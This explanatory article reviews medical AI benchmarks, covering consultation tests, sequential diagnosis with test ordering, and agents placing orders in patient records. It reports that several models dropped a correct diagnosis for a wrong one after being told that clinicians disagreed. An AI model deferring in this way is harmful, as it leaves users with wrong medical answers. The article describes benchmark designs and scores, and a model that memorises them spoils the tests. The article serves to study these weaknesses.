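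A system designed for consultations may do much better. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of simulated online consultations, reports that Google's AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than primary care physicians in text conversations with actors playing patients. But the advice doesn't affect the health of an actor or a program playing a patient. A real patient may misread the advice, ignore it or leave out an embarrassing symptom, and only a trial with real patients can measure how often that happens.

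### Wrong advice after a correct diagnosis

A patient may respond to a diagnosis by saying that another doctor, or the neighbours, said something different. Fang and colleagues, who found a format gap of about 20 points when models received cases piece by piece, also tested how the models responded to such opinions.

Each model wrote a diagnosis without being given answer options, then received a message naming a wrong diagnosis. One version of the message attributed this diagnosis to several experienced clinicians who had independently reviewed the case, and the other attributed it to several neighbours with no medical training. Neither version contained new findings. The model then had to reconsider its answer, and it could abstain both before and after the message.

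| Model | Correct without advice | After neighbours' advice | After clinicians' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4% | 61.8% | 25.0% |
| Med42-70B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 20.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% |
| Med42-8B | 46.2% | 42.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.7% | 40.6% | 20.9% |

The neighbours' advice had little effect on the models, but the clinicians' advice lowered every model's accuracy. The four medical models lost the most. MedGemma-27B replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 320 of the 1,035 cases and with an abstention in another 77. Of the 320 wrong diagnoses, 97% matched the one in the message.

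These models had already written the correct diagnosis, so a lack of knowledge about the disease can't explain the errors. The user would still end the conversation with a wrong answer. An exam that records only the first answer can't detect this weakness.

Some deference is reasonable, because independent agreement among several experienced doctors is evidence. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which wrong advice also made physicians less accurate. The two messages also differed in content, because only the clinicians claimed to have reviewed the case. When the researchers changed only the source, GPT-5-mini scored 64.9% after the clinicians' advice and 71.8% after the neighbours', a difference of about 7 points, which is about half the original one.

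A message that mentions the correct diagnosis can work like an answer option. In another control, GPT-5-mini scored 59.4% when the message named only the wrong diagnosis and 82.9% when it named both diagnoses without saying how many clinicians supported each. The second score was 10 points higher than its accuracy with no advice, probably because the message turned an open question into a choice between two answers. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when the message said that only one of five clinicians supported the correct diagnosis, and rose to 90.0% when it said that four did.

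The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same weakness in a check on 50 cases. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 68% after the clinicians' advice, a difference of only eight cases, but it never used the option to abstain.

### Ordering tests one at a time

Besides asking questions, doctors can order blood tests, scans and biopsies, each with its own cost and delay. In the Microsoft study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test whether models choose these investigations well.

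The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each step, it can ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis. A second model, the *gatekeeper*, has the full case file and releases a finding only on request. If the system orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. In early trials, it replied "not available" instead, which hinted that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

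The scoring has two parts:

- **Accuracy.** A model judge compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would stay largely the same.
- **Cost.** Each round of questions counts as a visit and costs $300. The price of each test comes from a US health system's price list.

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
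| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 treated a reaction to antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO began with a question about hand sanitiser and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

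The physicians' score of 19.9% is a poor guide to how well doctors perform at work. All 21 were generalists, and they were not allowed to use search engines or other sources, partly because the answers are online. They also saw only the 56 most recent cases, although the models did no worse on those than on the rest.

The benchmark contains no healthy patients or minor illnesses, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often a system diagnoses a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. The gatekeeper also answers in clinical language, so the benchmark tests how well a system chooses questions but not how well it interprets a patient's own words.

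Models from 2026 have taken a similar test called AgentClinic, in which they question a simulated patient and request examinations. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Cura 1T* that Kimi-K2.6, a general model, diagnosed 75.4% of cases correctly. Cura 1T, a version their company trained further for medicine, reached 79.6%. The main failure they had to correct was diagnosing before gathering enough evidence, which the dermatologists also saw in GPT-4.

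### Acting on patient records

Some systems go beyond advice and place orders in a patient's electronic record. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients, with 300 tasks written by two physicians.

In one task, the agent has to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order replacement potassium. The instructions give the dose as 10 units for every 0.1 below 3.5. If the latest result is 3.2, the agent has to find that result, calculate a dose of 30 units, and submit an order with the right drug code, dose and patient number.

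A program compares the agent's answers to questions about a record with reference answers, and it checks the fields of submitted orders against a set of rules. The agent has one attempt and at most eight steps, and an invalid request counts as a failure.

In early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It completed 85.33% of those that only required finding information, but 54.00% of those that required changing a record. Some failures were due to formatting rather than medical mistakes. An agent that replied "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" failed because the program accepted only the number. Gemini 2.0 Flash made invalid requests in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped them in code formatting.

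Scores have since risen sharply. *Cura 1T* reports July 2026 results in which Claude Opus 4.8 completed 93.7% of the tasks and Cura 1T itself completed 94.0%. Better software around a model can also raise its score. *Medmarks* cites a later version of the benchmark in which adding a memory component raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 91.0% to 98.0% without changing the model's medical knowledge.

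The tasks in MedAgentBench are short, and the program checks orders without carrying them out. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test made from 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. An agent has to search the record, interpret what it finds, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. The orders change a working copy of the record, and the grading program then checks the result.

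Each task has several checkpoints, 670 in all, and the agent must pass every one to complete the task. This is a strict rule. An agent that passed each checkpoint 90% of the time would complete only about half the tasks if its errors were independent:

> 0.9^6.7 ≈ 0.49

The best model in May 2026, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks in a single attempt but succeeded in all three attempts on only 28.0%. The older GPT-5.4 finished 77.7% of the subtasks in *MedHarnessBench* (2026) but scored 33.0% on whole tasks.

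In November 2026, *InclusionMed* reran PhysicianBench on newer models. Its published averages imply that the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored about 56 out of 100 across PhysicianBench and a set of computing tasks from medical research.

### Whether a low score means false medical knowledge

These tests also measure communication, tool use and judgement, so a system can fail them even if every medical fact in its replies is right. This is one reason the scores look so much worse than exam results.

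*TeleMedBench* reports some of these abilities separately. A model conducts an online consultation with a simulated patient who raises worries, and it can open documents, place orders and arrange follow-up. To pass a case, it must pass on clinical decisions, consultation quality and tool use. The best model passed all three in 23.4% of the 579 public cases.

Many of those failures could occur without a medical error. Under one criterion, a consultation fails if any tool returns an error message. Another criterion covers the format and placement of entries in the final note, whether or not they are true. Claude Opus 5 was among the leaders on clinical decisions, but poor tool use lowered its overall result. A separate criterion measures the accuracy of the model's medical statements, and a buyer who cares about factual reliability should ask for that figure instead of the overall pass rate.

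PhysicianBench also suggests that models often fail for reasons other than a lack of medical knowledge. About half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, but when Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, they found few outright wrong conclusions. The models more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They also sometimes wrote the correct action in the note but never placed the order.

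This is a good defence of the models' medical knowledge, but only a partial defence of their factual reliability. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that one patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine that the patient's record listed. That false statement about the patient could lead to a harmful prescription even if everything the model wrote about the drug was true.

Low scores can also have causes other than poor communication. On HealthBench Professional, which grades replies to clinicians, *InclusionMed* found that all ten leading models scored highest on patient communication. Their median score was 69.1 for communication and 55.5 for clinical decisions. Zhu and colleagues also found that models that asked more questions and wrote longer replies tended to make better clinical decisions, but more of their consultations contained misleading or potentially harmful statements. This may be due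 to the length of the replies rather than the questions, since longer replies contain more claims that could be wrong.

An agent's mistakes in using tools can hide medical errors. If it never finds a potassium result, the test can't show whether it would have misread the number. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) reports this problem in agents that search patient records. Extra guidance helped them complete more tasks but made them worse at recognising when a record contained too little evidence.

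*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) can separate these causes because it tests each model in three conditions. The model answers once with the relevant records in front of it, once with the same records while working in steps as an agent, and once after finding the records itself. An error in the first condition can't come from a failed search. If the model succeeds in the first two and fails only in the third, it probably didn't find what it needed.
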